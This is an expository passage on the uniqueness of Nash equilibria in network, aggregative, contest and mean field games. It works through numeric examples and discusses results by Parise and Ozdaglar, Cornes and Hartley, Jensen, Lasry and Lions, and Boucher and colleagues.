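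At K = 0.4, everyone choosing about 0.45 is an equilibrium in both networks. The prism has no other equilibrium, but the two-sided network has two more, in which one group chooses 1 and the other 0. The inactive players face an exposure of 3, so they want 1 − 1.2 = −0.2 and choose 0.

Bramoullé and colleagues also give a quick way to judge how two-sided a network is. For any division of n players into two groups, take the number of links between the groups minus the number within them, and multiply by 2/n. The size of the smallest eigenvalue is at least this large. For the two-sided network, the best division gives (2/6) × 9 = 3, which is the exact value. For the prism, the best division has seven links between the groups and two within them, which gives about 1.67, while the exact value is 2.

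Some recent work on large networks uses only the largest eigenvalue. *Stochastic Graphon Games with Interventions* (2025) studies games on networks with N players and on graphons, the limits of these networks with a continuum of players. It guarantees uniqueness if the cross effect times the largest eigenvalue is below N times the own curvature. If weights are mutual and between 0 and 1, the largest eigenvalue never exceeds N, so a cross effect smaller than the own curvature is enough.

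This condition doesn't distinguish between substitutes and complements. If 100 players are all linked, it allows a cross effect up to 100/99, or about 1.01, times the own curvature. On the same network, the smallest-eigenvalue test would allow a cross effect up to 100 times the own curvature for a one-shot game of substitutes in which everyone responds alike.

### Players who respond differently

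In the linear game, all players have the same K. Suppose instead that ten players are all linked to each other, and that nine have K = 0.1 and one has K = 0.9. The smallest-eigenvalue test uses the highest K and gives 1 − 0.9 = 0.1, which is positive. Parise and Ozdaglar show that this game isn't strongly monotone but has the uniform P-function property, so its equilibrium is unique.

We can check this with Rosen's inequality. If the nine players raise their actions by 1 and the tenth lowers hers by 4.5, the left-hand side is 9 × 1.35 − 16.2 = −4.05, so the inequality fails with equal weights. If we divide each player's term by her own K, the left-hand side becomes 9 × 13.5 − 18 = 103.5. These weights work for every other set of changes because they make any two players' effects on each other equal. If a player's K varies with her exposure, no fixed weight can achieve this exactly, but Parise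 and Ozdaglar prove that the uniform P-function property still holds.

Parise and Ozdaglar's framework also covers players who choose several actions, such as levels of crime and education. If each extra unit of one activity changes the marginal payoff from the other by β, own curvature falls from 1 to 1 − |β|. For five linked players with K = 0.5 in each activity and no other effects across activities, the smallest-eigenvalue test becomes 1 − |β| − 0.5 > 0, which guarantees uniqueness if |β| < 0.5. They leave open whether this test still works when players choose several actions and respond with different strengths.

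### One-way links

When player i responds to player j but j doesn't respond to i, the smallest-eigenvalue test no longer applies, and the eigenvalues may not be real. The row-sum test is then more useful. Suppose five followers each respond to one leader, who responds to nobody, and K = 0.9. The largest row sum is 1, so the row-sum test gives 1 − 0.9 × 1 = 0.1, which is positive and guarantees uniqueness. The spectral norm is √5 ≈ 2.24, so the spectral-norm test gives 1 − 0.9 × √5 ≈ −1.01, which is inconclusive. The only equilibrium has the leader at 1 and the followers at 0.1.

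Parise and Ozdaglar give another example, a network of complements in which one "trend setter" influences everyone else much more than they influence one another. The spectral-norm test guarantees uniqueness for |K| below 0.57, and the row-sum test for |K| below 0.83. Parise and Ozdaglar equate the spectral-norm test with the condition of Ballester and colleagues, but for one-way links Ballester and colleagues use the spectral radius, which is the largest absolute value of any eigenvalue. The spectral radius never exceeds the row sum or the spectral norm, so the condition of Ballester and colleagues guarantees uniqueness at least up to 0.83, not just 0.57.

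In the network with one leader, the spectral radius is 0 because the leader affects the followers but they affect no one. The equilibrium is therefore unique however strongly the followers respond to the leader. If K is 3, for instance, we can measure the followers' actions in units four times as large. A change of 1 by the leader then changes each follower's action by at most ¾ of a unit, so the best-response map is a contraction.

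With substitutes and one-way links, the equilibrium may be unique even when the row sum, the spectral norm and the spectral radius are all too large to guarantee it. Suppose three players form a ring in which each responds only to the next, and K = 1.5. All three measures equal 1, so each test gives 1 − 1.5 = −0.5 and fails. Bramoullé and colleagues point out that Rosen's condition can still be applied by replacing each one-way link with a mutual link of half the weight. The smallest eigenvalue is then −½, so the test gives 1 − 0.75 = 0.25 and passes. In the only equilibrium, everyone chooses 0.4. A similar ring with yes-or-no actions had no equilibrium.

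Averages also create unequal links when players have different numbers of friends. If friendships are mutual, Bramoullé and colleagues show that the smallest-eigenvalue test still works if we weight the link between players with k_i and k_j friends by 1/√(k_i × k_j). Each link in the star then has weight ½, and the smallest eigenvalue is −1. The test guarantees uniqueness for K below 1 if players respond to the mean, compared with 0.5 if they respond to the sum. At K = 0.6 under the mean, the centre is no longer inactive, and all five players choose 0.625.

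### Responses that rise and then fall

In some races, players work harder when their rivals do, until they fall so far behind that they give up. Parise and Ozdaglar model this with actions from 1 to 5 and the best response

a_i = min(5, 1 + γ × N_i × (5 − N_i)),

where N_i is a weighted mean of the neighbours' actions and γ measures the strength of the interaction. The best response rises with N_i up to 2.5 and then falls, unless it has reached the upper limit. The smallest-eigenvalue test doesn't apply because actions are sometimes complements and sometimes substitutes. The slope is steepest at N_i = 5, where its size is 5γ. Since the weights sum to one, the largest row sum is 1, and the row-sum test guarantees a unique equilibrium for γ below 0.2.

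With two players, the equilibrium remains unique until γ reaches about 0.4866. The test is stricter than necessary because it uses the steepest slope anywhere, which occurs near 5, and neither player is near 5 in equilibrium at γ = 0.2. When γ reaches 0.4866, both players choose about 3.53 in equilibrium. The slope there is −1, so if one player does slightly more, the other does less by the same amount. Beyond this value of γ, two more equilibria appear, in which one player works hard and the other does little. At γ = 1, the three equilibria are (4.24, 4.24), (5, 1) and (1, 5).

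### Actions from a finite set

The eigenvalue tests assume that players can adjust their actions by small amounts. *Equilibria in heterogeneous multi-strategy network games* (2026) instead studies players who choose from a finite set of strategies. It gives necessary and sufficient conditions for an equilibrium to exist on specific kinds of network. It does not establish when the equilibrium is unique, but suggests that the smallest eigenvalue may help answer that question.

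The smallest-eigenvalue test can't carry over unchanged to games where players can choose only 0 or 1. For a linked pair with K = 0.6 who can choose any non-negative number, the test gives 0.4, and the only equilibrium has both choosing 0.625. If they can choose only 0 or 1, choosing 0 always earns 0, while choosing 1 earns ½ if the other player chooses 0 and −0.1 if the other chooses 1. Both (1, 0) and (0, 1) are therefore equilibria, and uniqueness requires K to be below ½ instead of 1.

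## Why can the equilibrium be unique under strong interactions when everyone faces the same total?

In Cournot competition, where firms that sell the same good compete in quantities, the contraction test fails with three or more firms, although the equilibrium is unique for any number of firms. Suppose the price is 100 − X, where X is total output, and each firm pays c per unit. If a firm's rivals produce Y in total, its best response is to produce (100 − c − Y)/2.

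The test fails because firms can overshoot. If each of five firms produces one more unit, each faces four more units from its rivals and wants to cut its own output by two. When firms repeatedly respond to one another, overshooting may keep their outputs from settling down, but it doesn't create a second equilibrium. Watts (1996), in *On the uniqueness of equilibrium in cournot oligopoly and other games*, observes that general uniqueness conditions for games with concave payoffs become harder to meet as the number of players grows. We can avoid this problem when all players face the same total.

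### One equation instead of n

A firm's backward reply x to a total X is its best response to the other X − x units, so x = (100 − c − (X − x))/2. This gives x = 100 − c − X, or 0 if that number is negative. Three firms with unit costs of 10, 20 and 30 therefore have the backward replies 90 − X, 80 − X and 70 − X. In equilibrium, they add up to X:

| Total X | Firm 1 | Firm 2 | Firm 3 | Sum of replies |
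|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 40 | 30 | 20 | 90 |
| 60 | 30 | 20 | 10 | 60 |
| 70 | 20 | 10 | 0 | 30 |

The sum falls as X rises, so it can equal X only once. Solving 240 − 3X = X gives X = 60, with outputs of 30, 20 and 10 and a price of 40. A fourth firm with a unit cost of 50 would have the backward reply 50 − X, which reaches zero at X = 50, so at X = 60 the firm stays out and the equilibrium doesn't change.

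Cornes and Hartley call the backward reply a replacement function because it gives the amount that a firm would exactly replace if that amount were removed from the total. For example, if we remove firm 1's 30 units from the total of 60, the other firms' 30 units remain, and firm 1's best response is (90 − 30)/2 = 30.

We can use the same equation to prove existence without a multidimensional fixed-point theorem. Firm 1 would produce 45 if it were alone, so it has no backward reply to a total below 45. At X = 45, its reply is 45 and the three replies sum to 105, which is more than X. At X = 90, all the replies are zero, so their sum is less than X. The sum changes continuously in between, so it must equal X somewhere.

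Other games can have the same backward replies. Suppose three households have incomes of 90, 80 and 70, and each gives part of its income to a public good. A household's payoff is its remaining income times the total of all gifts, (m_i − x_i) × X, where m_i is its income and x_i is its gift. Its backward reply is m_i − X, so the households give 30, 20 and 10.

The two games differ in how a newcomer affects the others. A fourth firm with a unit cost of 30, or a fourth household with an income of 70, would raise the total to 62 and reduce each of the first three actions by 2. Firm 1's profit would fall from 900 to 784, while each of the first three households' payoffs would rise from 3,600 to 3,844. Cornes and Hartley prove more generally that a newcomer who takes part raises the total, and that this helps the active players if a higher total raises their payoffs at a given action and hurts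 them if it lowers those payoffs.

### The slope of the replies

Suppose a player's best response changes by b for each unit that the others add. Her backward reply changes by b/(1 + b) for each unit of the total, so it falls by 1 when b = −0.5 and by 9 when b = −0.9. For any b between −1 and 0, the replies fall as the total rises, so there is at most one equilibrium, however many players there are.

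With complements, the backward replies rise with X, and their sum must rise more slowly than X. For n identical players, this requires n × b/(1 + b) < 1, or b < 1/(n − 1). This is also the contraction condition, so when best responses are straight lines with the same positive slope, a common total allows no stronger interactions than the contraction theorem does.

The method goes back to Selten's 1970 monograph. In 1977 Ferenc Szidarovszky and Sidney Yakowitz used it to prove that Cournot competition has exactly one equilibrium if the demand curve slopes downwards and is straight or bowed outwards, and no firm's marginal cost falls as its output rises. Under these conditions, each firm's backward reply falls as the total rises.

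Uniqueness can survive even if some replies rise. Let p′ be the slope of the price, p″ its rate of change, and c_i″ the rate at which firm i's marginal cost rises. An active firm's backward reply then has the slope

(p′ + x_i × p″)/(c_i″ − p′).

Suppose the denominator is positive for every firm and the sum of replies starts above X and ends below it. If the sum equaled X at two points, it would have to cross X from below, or at least touch it, at some equilibrium, where its slope would be 1 or more. So there is only one equilibrium if the slopes of the active firms' replies add up to less than 1 at every equilibrium. In the example, they add up to −3.

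*Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Uniqueness of a Cournot Equilibrium* (Kolstad and Mathiesen, 1987) expresses this kind of condition with the determinant of a matrix. The matrix shows how each active firm's marginal profit, with its sign reversed, responds to each active firm's output. The equilibrium is unique if and only if the determinant is positive at every equilibrium. When the denominators above are positive, the determinant has the same sign as 1 minus the sum of the slopes. For the three firms, the determinant is 4.

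Earlier uniqueness results assumed that no inactive firm is exactly on the verge of producing. Suppose the fourth firm's unit cost were 40. At the equilibrium total of 60, the price would equal that firm's cost, and the slope of its backward reply would jump from −1 to 0 at that total. The determinant would depend on whether we count the firm as active.

Gaudet and Salant (1991), in *Uniqueness of Cournot Equilibrium*, point out that such cases are common in games with several stages. For instance, an incumbent might first invest just enough in cheaper production to keep a rival out. Gaudet and Salant prove uniqueness without excluding these cases. In the example, the sum of replies still falls as X rises, so the equilibrium is unique despite the kink at 60. *Sufficient and necessary conditions for equilibrium uniqueness in aggregative games* (2015) improves on their result and gives conditions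 for aggregative games in general.

### Why shares are sometimes needed

Suppose three people compete for a prize, and each one's chance of winning equals her share of total effort. The prize is worth 60 to each of the first two and 40 to the third, and a unit of effort costs 1. If player i values the prize at V_i, her payoff is V_i × x_i/X − x_i. Her marginal payoff is V_i × (X − x_i)/X² − 1, and setting it to zero gives her backward reply:

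x_i = X − X²/V_i.

For a player who values the prize at 60, the reply rises until the total reaches 30 and then falls. When the total is small, each reply rises almost as fast as X, so the sum of the three replies rises almost three times as fast as X. The sum also equals X at X = 0, but that isn't an equilibrium, because any player could then win for certain with a tiny effort.

Dividing the backward reply by X gives the player's share of the total, 1 − X/V_i, which always falls as X rises. In equilibrium, the shares must add up to 1:

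(1 − X/60) + (1 − X/60) + (1 − X/40) = 3 − 7X/120 = 1.

The only solution is X = 240/7, or about 34.3. The shares are 3/7, 3/7 and 1/7, and the efforts are about 14.7, 14.7 and 4.9. A player takes part only if she values the prize at more than the total effort, so a fourth player who valued it at 30 would stay out.

*Existence, Uniqueness, and Comparative Statics in Contests* (Jensen, 2015) shows that a player's backward reply rises with the total as long as the player's chance of winning is at least one half. If two players value the prize at 120 and 60, total effort is 40, and the favourite contributes 26.7 of it.

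- If the underdog's valuation rises to 80, the total rises to 48 and the favourite defends her position by raising her effort to 28.8.
- If the favourite's valuation rises to 240 instead, the total also rises to 48, but the underdog cuts her effort from 13.3 to 9.6.

Jensen also allows for contests that nobody may win, such as a patent race. Adding a constant R to total effort X in the denominator gives player i a probability x_i/(R + X) of winning. If R = 22.5 and two players each value the prize at 60, each exerts effort 11.25 and wins with probability ¼, and half the time nobody wins.

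More generally, a player's effort may have an impact h_i(x_i) on her chances and a cost c_i(x_i). Jensen proves that the equilibrium is unique if three conditions hold:

- Impact and cost both rise smoothly with effort, and no effort means no impact.
- The marginal cost of an extra unit of impact never falls as effort rises.
- If nobody else makes an effort, each player gains by making a small one.

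The proof shows that as total impact increases, no player's share of it rises, and at any equilibrium at least one player's share strictly falls.

### Cornes and Hartley's theorem

Cornes and Hartley found conditions that cover contests, competing firms, public goods and shared resources together. Each player chooses a number from zero up to some limit. Payoffs are continuous, except that they may jump when everyone chooses zero, as in a contest. Each player must also be "regular", which means:

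- Her best responses to any total of the others' actions form a single point or an unbroken interval.
- She has at most one backward reply to any positive total.
- For any share from just above 0 up to 1, there is at most one total at which her backward reply is that share of the total.

The third condition ensures that a player's share never takes the same positive value twice. Because her action has an upper limit, her share approaches zero as the total grows. Since the share is also continuous, it can only fall, so the sum of the shares also falls and equals 1 at most once.

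An equilibrium with at least one active player exists if some player would choose a positive action when alone, because her share is 1 when the total equals that action. If there is no such player, existence requires the shares to add up to more than 1 when the total is close to zero. In the contest, each share is close to 1 when the total is close to zero, so an equilibrium exists with two or more contestants. With only one, there is no equilibrium because she would always prefer a smaller positive effort.

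When payoffs are smooth, we can check the conditions with derivatives. We write a player's marginal payoff as a function of her own action and the total. Wherever this marginal payoff is zero, it must fall when her action rises and the total stays fixed, and also when her action and the total rise by the same proportion.

For Cournot competition, the second test has a simple interpretation. A firm with share σ has a marginal revenue of

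(1 − σ) × price + σ × industry marginal revenue,

where industry marginal revenue is the extra revenue that all firms together would earn from one more unit. If both the price and industry marginal revenue fall as total output rises, so does this average. Cornes and Hartley therefore obtain a unique equilibrium, provided at least one firm would produce when alone, if demand is smooth and downward-sloping, industry revenue is strictly concave in total output, and costs are convex. von Mouche and Quartieri (2015), in *Cournot Equilibrium Uniqueness in Case of Concave Industry Revenue*, give a simple proof for concave industry revenue. They extend the theory to another family of price functions in *Cournot equilibrium uniqueness via demi-concavity*.

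A kink in demand can make the equilibrium non-unique. In Cornes and Hartley's example, two firms each have a unit cost of ⅓, and the price is 2 − X up to a total of 1, after which it falls twice as fast. Any outputs between ⅓ and ⅔ that add up to 1 are an equilibrium, because producing more would lower the price too much to be worthwhile and producing less would raise it too little. The total and the price are the same in every equilibrium, but the firms' shares of the market can differ.

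Concave industry revenue is a weaker requirement than Novshek's condition for existence, under which best responses must fall. Cornes and Sato (2016), in *Existence and Uniqueness of Nash Equilibrium in Aggregative Games*, use shares to study constant-elasticity demand, where best responses can rise and then fall. Suppose the price is 1/X^α, where X is total output, so a 1 per cent rise in total output lowers the price by about α per cent. A firm with unit cost c then has the share (1 − c × X^α)/α, and its best response rises with its rivals' output if its share exceeds 1/(1 + α).

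Each share starts at 1/α, so n identical firms have an equilibrium only if n exceeds α. With α = 2, two firms have no equilibrium. However little they produce, at least one would gain by producing less, because the price would rise so much. Three firms with a unit cost of ⅓ have exactly one equilibrium, in which each produces ⅓ and the price is 1. Cornes and Hartley prove uniqueness for identical firms with convex costs when n exceeds α.

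The theorem also covers some games with strong complements. Suppose three traders search for partners, and a trader who makes effort x_i has the payoff x_i × (0.44 + the others' total effort) − x_i³/3. Her best response is √(0.44 + the others' total effort). Where the others' total is zero, its slope is about 0.75, which gives r ≈ 1.5, so the contraction test fails. Yet each trader's share of the total falls as the total rises, because her marginal cost grows more than in proportion to her effort, so the only equilibrium has everyone choosing 2.2. Without the constant 0.44, there would be a second equilibrium in which nobody searches. The theorem doesn't rule this out because it counts only equilibria with some activity.

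Cornes and Hartley also show that their conditions on individual players are nearly the weakest possible. One player can meet slightly weaker conditions, under which her share may stay level over a range of totals or drop suddenly. If a player fails even these, her game with some regular opponent has several equilibria or none. A particular game may still have a unique equilibrium, because a faster fall in the others' shares can offset one player's rising share.

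### When replies rise faster than the total

If best responses fall by more than one unit for each unit the others add, b is below −1 and b/(1 + b) is above 1, so the backward reply rises faster than the total. The linked pair from the last section is an example, with best responses of 1 minus 1.2 times the other's action, or 0 if that is negative.

An active player's backward reply is 6X − 5, which rises six times as fast as X. Between X = 5/6 and X = 1, a reply of 0 is also possible, so the total no longer determines what each player does. If both players are active, their replies add up to X when 12X − 10 = X, so X = 10/11, which is the equal equilibrium. If only one is active, 6X − 5 = X, so X = 1, and either player can be the active one.

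Competing firms can respond this strongly if they have large economies of scale. When the price falls by 1 for each unit of output, b is below −1 if a firm's marginal cost falls by more than 1 per unit and its profit is still concave.

Paccagnan, Kamgarpour and Lygeros, in *On Aggregative and Mean Field Games with Applications to Electricity Markets*, give an example at the boundary. Two buyers each choose an amount from 0 to 1. Each pays a price per unit equal to the total amount bought, and gets a discount off her bill equal to the square of her own amount. Buyer 1 pays x_1 × (x_1 + x_2) − x_1², which is x_1 × x_2, and so does buyer 2. If either buys nothing, both pay zero, the lowest possible amount, so every such profile is an equilibrium, and the equilibrium total can be anything from 0 to 1.

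### When players face different aggregates

A common number in everyone's payoff isn't always enough to define backward replies. Suppose each of three players has a payoff that depends on her own action and on x_1 × x_2 + x_3². To decide whether to do more, player 1 has to know how much her action would change this number, which depends on x_2 and can't be worked out from the number alone.

Cornes and Hartley (2001), in *Disguised Aggregative Games*, identify the smooth, increasing aggregates that avoid this problem. Each player's effect on the aggregate must depend only on her own action and the aggregate. They prove that we can then rescale each player's action separately so that the aggregate is an increasing function of the sum of the rescaled actions. A product of positive actions qualifies, for example, because its logarithm is the sum of the actions' logarithms.

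Firms that sell different brands can also face the same total after their outputs are transformed. In one of Cornes and Hartley's examples, consumers' demand depends on the sum of the square roots of the firms' outputs. If x_i is the square root of firm i's output and X is the sum, the firm's profit is (a − b × X) × x_i − c_i × x_i², and its backward reply is (a − b × X)/(b + 2c_i). With a = 12, b = 1 and two firms with c_i = ½, each reply is (12 − X)/2. The two replies sum to X only when X = 6, so each firm chooses x_i = 3 and produces 9 units.

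On most networks, no such rescaling is possible, and removing links can then create equilibria. Suppose four players are all linked to one another, and each one's best response is 1 minus 0.7 times the others' total, or 0 if that is negative. Their backward replies fall as the total rises, and the only equilibrium has everyone choosing about 0.32. Removing three of the six links can leave the line from the last section, which has three equilibria. Each player on the line responds to fewer people, but the total no longer determines her exposure.

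### Many small players

In a very large population, one person's action hardly affects the average, so everyone faces nearly the same exposure. Suppose each person chooses how much electricity to use and pays 3X per unit, where X is average use. Half the people value x units at 6x − ½x² and the other half at 4x − ½x². Their best responses are 6 − 3X and 4 − 3X, or 0 if these are negative. The average response falls as X rises, so it equals X only at X = 1.25, when the two groups use 2.25 and 0.25. The equilibrium is unique even though each person's response has a slope of −3, which makes r equal to 3, far above the limit of the contraction theorem.

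A slope below −1 produced several equilibria in the linked pair because one player could be active, facing an exposure of 0, while the other was inactive, facing an exposure of 1. In a large population, people with the same tastes face the same average, so they can't split into active and inactive groups unless they are indifferent.

Between these extremes, the permitted interaction strength grows with the number of players. If each of n players responds to the mean of the others' actions with a slope of −K, each responds to the others' total with a slope of −K/(n − 1). Each player's backward reply falls as the total of all players' actions rises if K is below n − 1. This limit is 1 for two players and 100 for 101 players.

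Jean-Michel Lasry and Pierre-Louis Lions, who introduced mean field games in 2006 to study very large populations, used a condition that expresses the same idea for whole distributions. Let m(a) be the share of people who choose action a, and F(a, m) the payoff from that action. In its strict form, the Lasry–Lions condition requires, for any two different distributions m and m′,

Σ [F(a, m) − F(a, m′)] × [m(a) − m′(a)] < 0,

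where the sum is over all actions. Actions that become more crowded must, on balance, become less attractive. In Lasry and Lions's own games, people control a state that changes over time, such as their position in a crowd, and the condition applies to the distribution of these states.

Suppose drivers choose between road A, which takes 30 minutes times the share of drivers on it, and road B, which always takes 25 minutes. If the share on A rises by 0.1, A takes 3 minutes longer and B takes the same time as before. The sum is (−3) × 0.1 + 0 × (−0.1) = −0.3, so the condition holds. In the only equilibrium, five-sixths of the drivers take A.

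The sum is positive if people instead choose whether to go to a party, where going is worth the share of people who go and staying home is always worth ½. This game has three equilibria, in which nobody goes, half go, or everyone goes.

To see why the condition rules out a second equilibrium, suppose m and m′ are both equilibria. When the distribution is m, the actions people choose under m earn at least as much on average as those they choose under m′. When the distribution is m′, the reverse is true. Adding the two inequalities shows that the sum in the condition is at least zero, which contradicts the condition. Rosen's condition rules out two equilibria in much the same way.

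Jacquot and Wan (2018), in *Nonsmooth Aggregative Games with Coupling Constraints and Infinitely Many Classes of Players*, prove uniqueness for a continuum of people whose tastes and sets of possible actions may all differ. An action can be a list of numbers, such as electricity use in each hour of the day, so there may be several totals. Each person pays prices that depend on the totals, one for each item on her list, and gets a private benefit from the list.

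If private benefits are concave and the price rises with the total, every equilibrium has the same total. With several totals, "rises" means that for any two different lists of totals, if you multiply the change in each total by the change in its price, the products add up to a positive number. If private benefits are strictly concave, individual actions are unique too. Jacquot and Wan also allow limits on the totals, such as the capacity of a power grid. They define equilibrium through a variational inequality over all the profiles that respect the limits, because one person in a continuum can't break or satisfy a limit alone.

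Paccagnan and colleagues prove a similar result for any finite number of players. Their main example is a fleet of electric cars whose owners spread their charging over the day. If the price is a linear function of average use and rises with it in the same sense, the game has exactly one equilibrium. Earlier work on these games had proved only that an approximate equilibrium exists, with an error that shrinks as the number of players grows.

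Jacquot and Wan show that the equilibria of finite games approach that of the continuum when the condition holds by some margin. In Cournot competition, for example, if n firms have a unit cost of 10 and the price is 100 − X, their total output X is 90n/(n + 1), which is 45 for one firm, 81 for nine and 89.1 for ninety-nine. As n grows, total output approaches 90, where the price equals the unit cost, and total profit falls towards zero. In the continuum, only the total is unique, because at a price of 10 the firms earn no profit on any unit and don't care how much they produce.

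## What if people follow a social norm that is not an average?

The network tests in the previous sections mostly assume that a player's exposure is a sum or a mean of her peers' actions, so the weight of each peer doesn't depend on what that peer does. But people may pay attention to a peer because her action stands out. Boucher and colleagues list earlier studies of the influence of the highest-achieving peers ("shining lights"), the lowest-achieving peers ("bad apples"), and both at once.

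Which neighbour sets the norm may depend on why people watch one another. If one neighbour's good experience is enough to show that a loan is safe, the norm is set by the neighbour most likely to adopt. If a project works only when everyone joins, it is set by the neighbour least likely to join. *When the Norm is Wrong* interprets very high values of the CES exponent β as the first case and very low values as the second.

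Tchuente derives other norms from social disapproval, taking the norm to be the action that minimises the total disapproval a person can expect from her peers. If disapproval grows with the square of her distance from each peer's action, the norm is the mean. If it grows in proportion to the distance, the norm is the median. If it grows in proportion to the distance but falling short of a peer draws three times as much disapproval as exceeding the peer by the same amount, the norm is the 75 per cent quantile. With three equally weighted peers at 0.2, 0.3 and 0.7, the mean is 0.4, the median is 0.3 and the 75 per cent quantile is 0.7.

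The smooth maximum fits someone who chooses how to divide her attention among her peers. She maximizes the attention-weighted average of their actions minus a penalty for departing from the original weights g_ij. The penalty is the relative entropy of her chosen weights with respect to g_ij, divided by κ. The highest value she can reach is the smooth maximum. With the same three peers and κ = 10, she gives about 98% of her attention to the peer whose action is 0.7.

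### Axioms for aggregators

Tchuente lists four requirements for an aggregator that behaves like a mean:

- Only the peers' actions and weights matter, not their names.
- If a peer raises her action, the exposure doesn't fall.
- If all peers choose the same action, the exposure equals that action.
- Aggregating in two stages, first within subgroups and then across them, gives the same result as aggregating everyone at once.

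If the aggregator is also continuous and rises strictly with each peer's action, a theorem by Kolmogorov and Nagumo shows that it must be a quasi-arithmetic mean:

N_i = φ⁻¹(Σ g_ij φ(a_j)), where φ is a strictly increasing function.

We use a function φ to convert each action to another scale, take the ordinary mean there, and convert the result back. The norm is the mean if φ(a) = a and the smooth maximum if φ(a) = exp(κa). It is the CES norm if φ(a) is a power of a, and the geometric mean if φ(a) = log a. The geometric mean is the limit of the CES norm as β approaches 0.

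The maximum and minimum satisfy the four axioms but aren't strictly increasing, because most peers can change their actions a little without affecting either one. Both are limits of quasi-arithmetic means. The median fails the axiom about subgroups. For example, the median of 1, 2, 3, 8 and 9 is 3, but if we replace 3, 8 and 9 with their own median, we get 1, 2, 8, 8 and 8, whose median is 8.

Two further properties help prove uniqueness. An aggregator "shifts" if adding t to every peer's action adds t to the exposure, and it "scales" if multiplying every peer's action by a positive number t multiplies the exposure by t. As Tchuente notes, the mean is the only quasi-arithmetic mean that has both properties. The smooth maximum shifts but doesn't scale, while the CES norm scales but shifts only at β = 1.

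### Raising every peer by the same amount

If an aggregator shifts and never falls when a peer's action rises, then L_Φ = 1 in the max distance.

To prove this, let a and a′ be two profiles at max distance d, so that each player's actions in the two profiles differ by at most d. Adding d to every action in a′ gives a profile at least as high as a, so Φ(a) ≤ Φ(a′) + d. Likewise, Φ(a′) ≤ Φ(a) + d, so the exposures differ by at most d. L_Φ can't be below 1, because raising every action by t moves the exposure by t.

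This lemma covers the mean, the maximum, the minimum, the smooth maximum and every quantile, so the contraction theorem guarantees a unique equilibrium for any of these norms if L_b is below 1. The bound holds for each player separately, so some players can follow the maximum while others follow the median. In the three-person conformity game, L_b is ½, so there is exactly one equilibrium whether people follow the lowest, the mean or the highest of the other two actions.

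For quantiles, this requires a fixed rule for ties, because leaving ties open can add equilibria.

Some recent models let a peer's influence depend on her rank. *Quantile Peer Effect Models* presents one, and *When the Norm is Wrong* cites another, by Herstad, Houndetoungan and Shin (2026). Both models allow influence that isn't monotone. For instance, a student might work more when her highest-achieving friend does, but less when her lowest-achieving friend does.

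The lemma applies to each quantile in such a mixture, though not directly to the mixture itself. Suppose the best response is c_i plus a sum of quantiles with coefficients λ_k. If no peer's action changes by more than d, no quantile does either, so the best response changes by at most d times the sum of the |λ_k|. The equilibrium is therefore unique if this sum is below 1. With a coefficient of 0.6 on the highest action and −0.3 on the lowest, the sum is 0.9.

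### Raising every peer by the same proportion

When actions are positive, we can also compare two profiles by ratios. For example, player 1's actions in (0.2, 0.5) and (0.3, 0.4) differ by a factor of 1.5, and player 2's by a factor of 1.25. The larger factor is 1.5, and its logarithm is the distance between the profiles in the Thompson metric.

An aggregator that scales and never falls when a peer's action rises doesn't magnify these proportional differences. Suppose no action differs between a and a′ by more than a factor of R. Multiplying every action in a′ by R gives a profile at least as high as a, so Φ(a) ≤ R × Φ(a′). Swapping a and a′ gives Φ(a′) ≤ R × Φ(a), so the exposures also differ by at most a factor of R.

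The CES norm has this property for every β, as do quantiles and sums, but the smooth maximum does not. If peers choosing 0.2, 0.3 and 0.7 all double their actions, the smooth maximum at κ = 10 rises from 0.593 to 1.290, which is more than double.

When β is at least 1, adding t to every action raises the CES norm by at most t, by Minkowski's inequality. The proof of the first lemma needs only this bound, so L_Φ is 1. When β is below 1, the norm can rise by more than t. For example, adding 0.1 to each of the three actions raises the norm by 0.090 at β = 2 but by 0.110 at β = 0.

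The slope of the CES norm with respect to peer j's action is

g_ij × (N_i/a_j)^(1−β).

For 0 ≤ β < 1, the slope grows without limit if one peer's action approaches zero while the others stay where they are. For negative β, the slope stays bounded because a very low action also makes the norm very low. In that case, L_Φ is d^(1/|β|) with d equally weighted peers. With two peers, L_Φ is 2 at β = −1 but 1,024 at β = −0.1.

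| Aggregator | Shifts | Scales | L_Φ in the max distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean, maximum, minimum, quantile | Yes | Yes | 1 |
| Smooth maximum | Yes | No | 1 |
| CES norm, β above 1 | No | Yes | 1 |
| CES norm, β from 0 up to 1 | No | Yes | Unlimited |
| CES norm, β below 0 | No | Yes | d^(1/\|β\|) with d equal peers |
| Sum | No | Yes | Number of peers |

A steep norm doesn't have to produce several equilibria. Suppose three people each have the best response

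a_i = 0.01 + 0.9 × (geometric mean of the other two actions).

If the other two choose 0.01 and 1, their geometric mean is 0.1, and the slope of the best response with respect to the lower action is 0.9 × ½ × 0.1/0.01 = 4.5. Raising that action by 0.01, to 0.02, raises the best response by about 0.037, so the best-response map is not a contraction in the max distance. The game still has only one equilibrium, in which everyone chooses 0.1. The geometric mean of the others' actions can't exceed the highest action, h, so h is at most 0.01 + 0.9h and therefore at most 0.1. By the same argument, the lowest action is at least 0.1.

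Tchuente makes the contraction argument work by restricting actions to values away from zero. If all actions lie between a lowest value and a highest value, the slope formula implies that L_Φ is at most (highest/lowest)^(1−β) for β below 1. This bound can still be very large. With a geometric mean and actions between 0.01 and 1, it is 100, so L_b would have to be below 0.01 for the argument to work.

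### Least and greatest equilibria with a CES norm

Boucher and colleagues prove uniqueness for every β without such a restriction. In their model, a player's payoff is

α_i a_i + θ_1 a_i N_i − ½a_i² − ½θ_2(a_i − N_i)²,

where α_i is positive, θ_1 measures spillovers and θ_2 measures the taste for conformity. The best response is a_i = c_i + λN_i, with c_i = α_i/(1 + θ_2) and λ = (θ_1 + θ_2)/(1 + θ_2). The theorem requires λ to be between 0 and 1, and the spillover part of it, θ_1/(1 + θ_2), to be between 0 and 1 as well.

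The slope λ is below 1 exactly when θ_1 is below 1, so the taste for conformity can be arbitrarily strong. As stated, the theorem excludes pure conformism (θ_1 = 0), but the proof uses only the value of λ, so it covers that case too.

Best responses rise with peers' actions, so the game has a least and a greatest equilibrium. Boucher and colleagues show that these are the same, using different arguments for β below 1 and β above 1. For β above 1, the norm is convex, and they show that the best-response map is a contraction in the max distance.

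When β is at most 1, the norm is concave. For the proof, suppose the least equilibrium, l, differs from the greatest, h. Let z be the first profile on the straight line from h through l at which some player j's action reaches zero. Since l lies between h and z, it is a weighted average of them, with some weight w on h.

By concavity, player j's best response to l is at least w times her best response to h plus (1 − w) times her best response to z. Her best response to h is her action h_j, because h is an equilibrium. Her best response to z is positive, because c_j is positive. Her best response to l is therefore more than w × h_j. But her action in l equals w × h_j, because her action in z is zero. This contradicts the assumption that l is an equilibrium.

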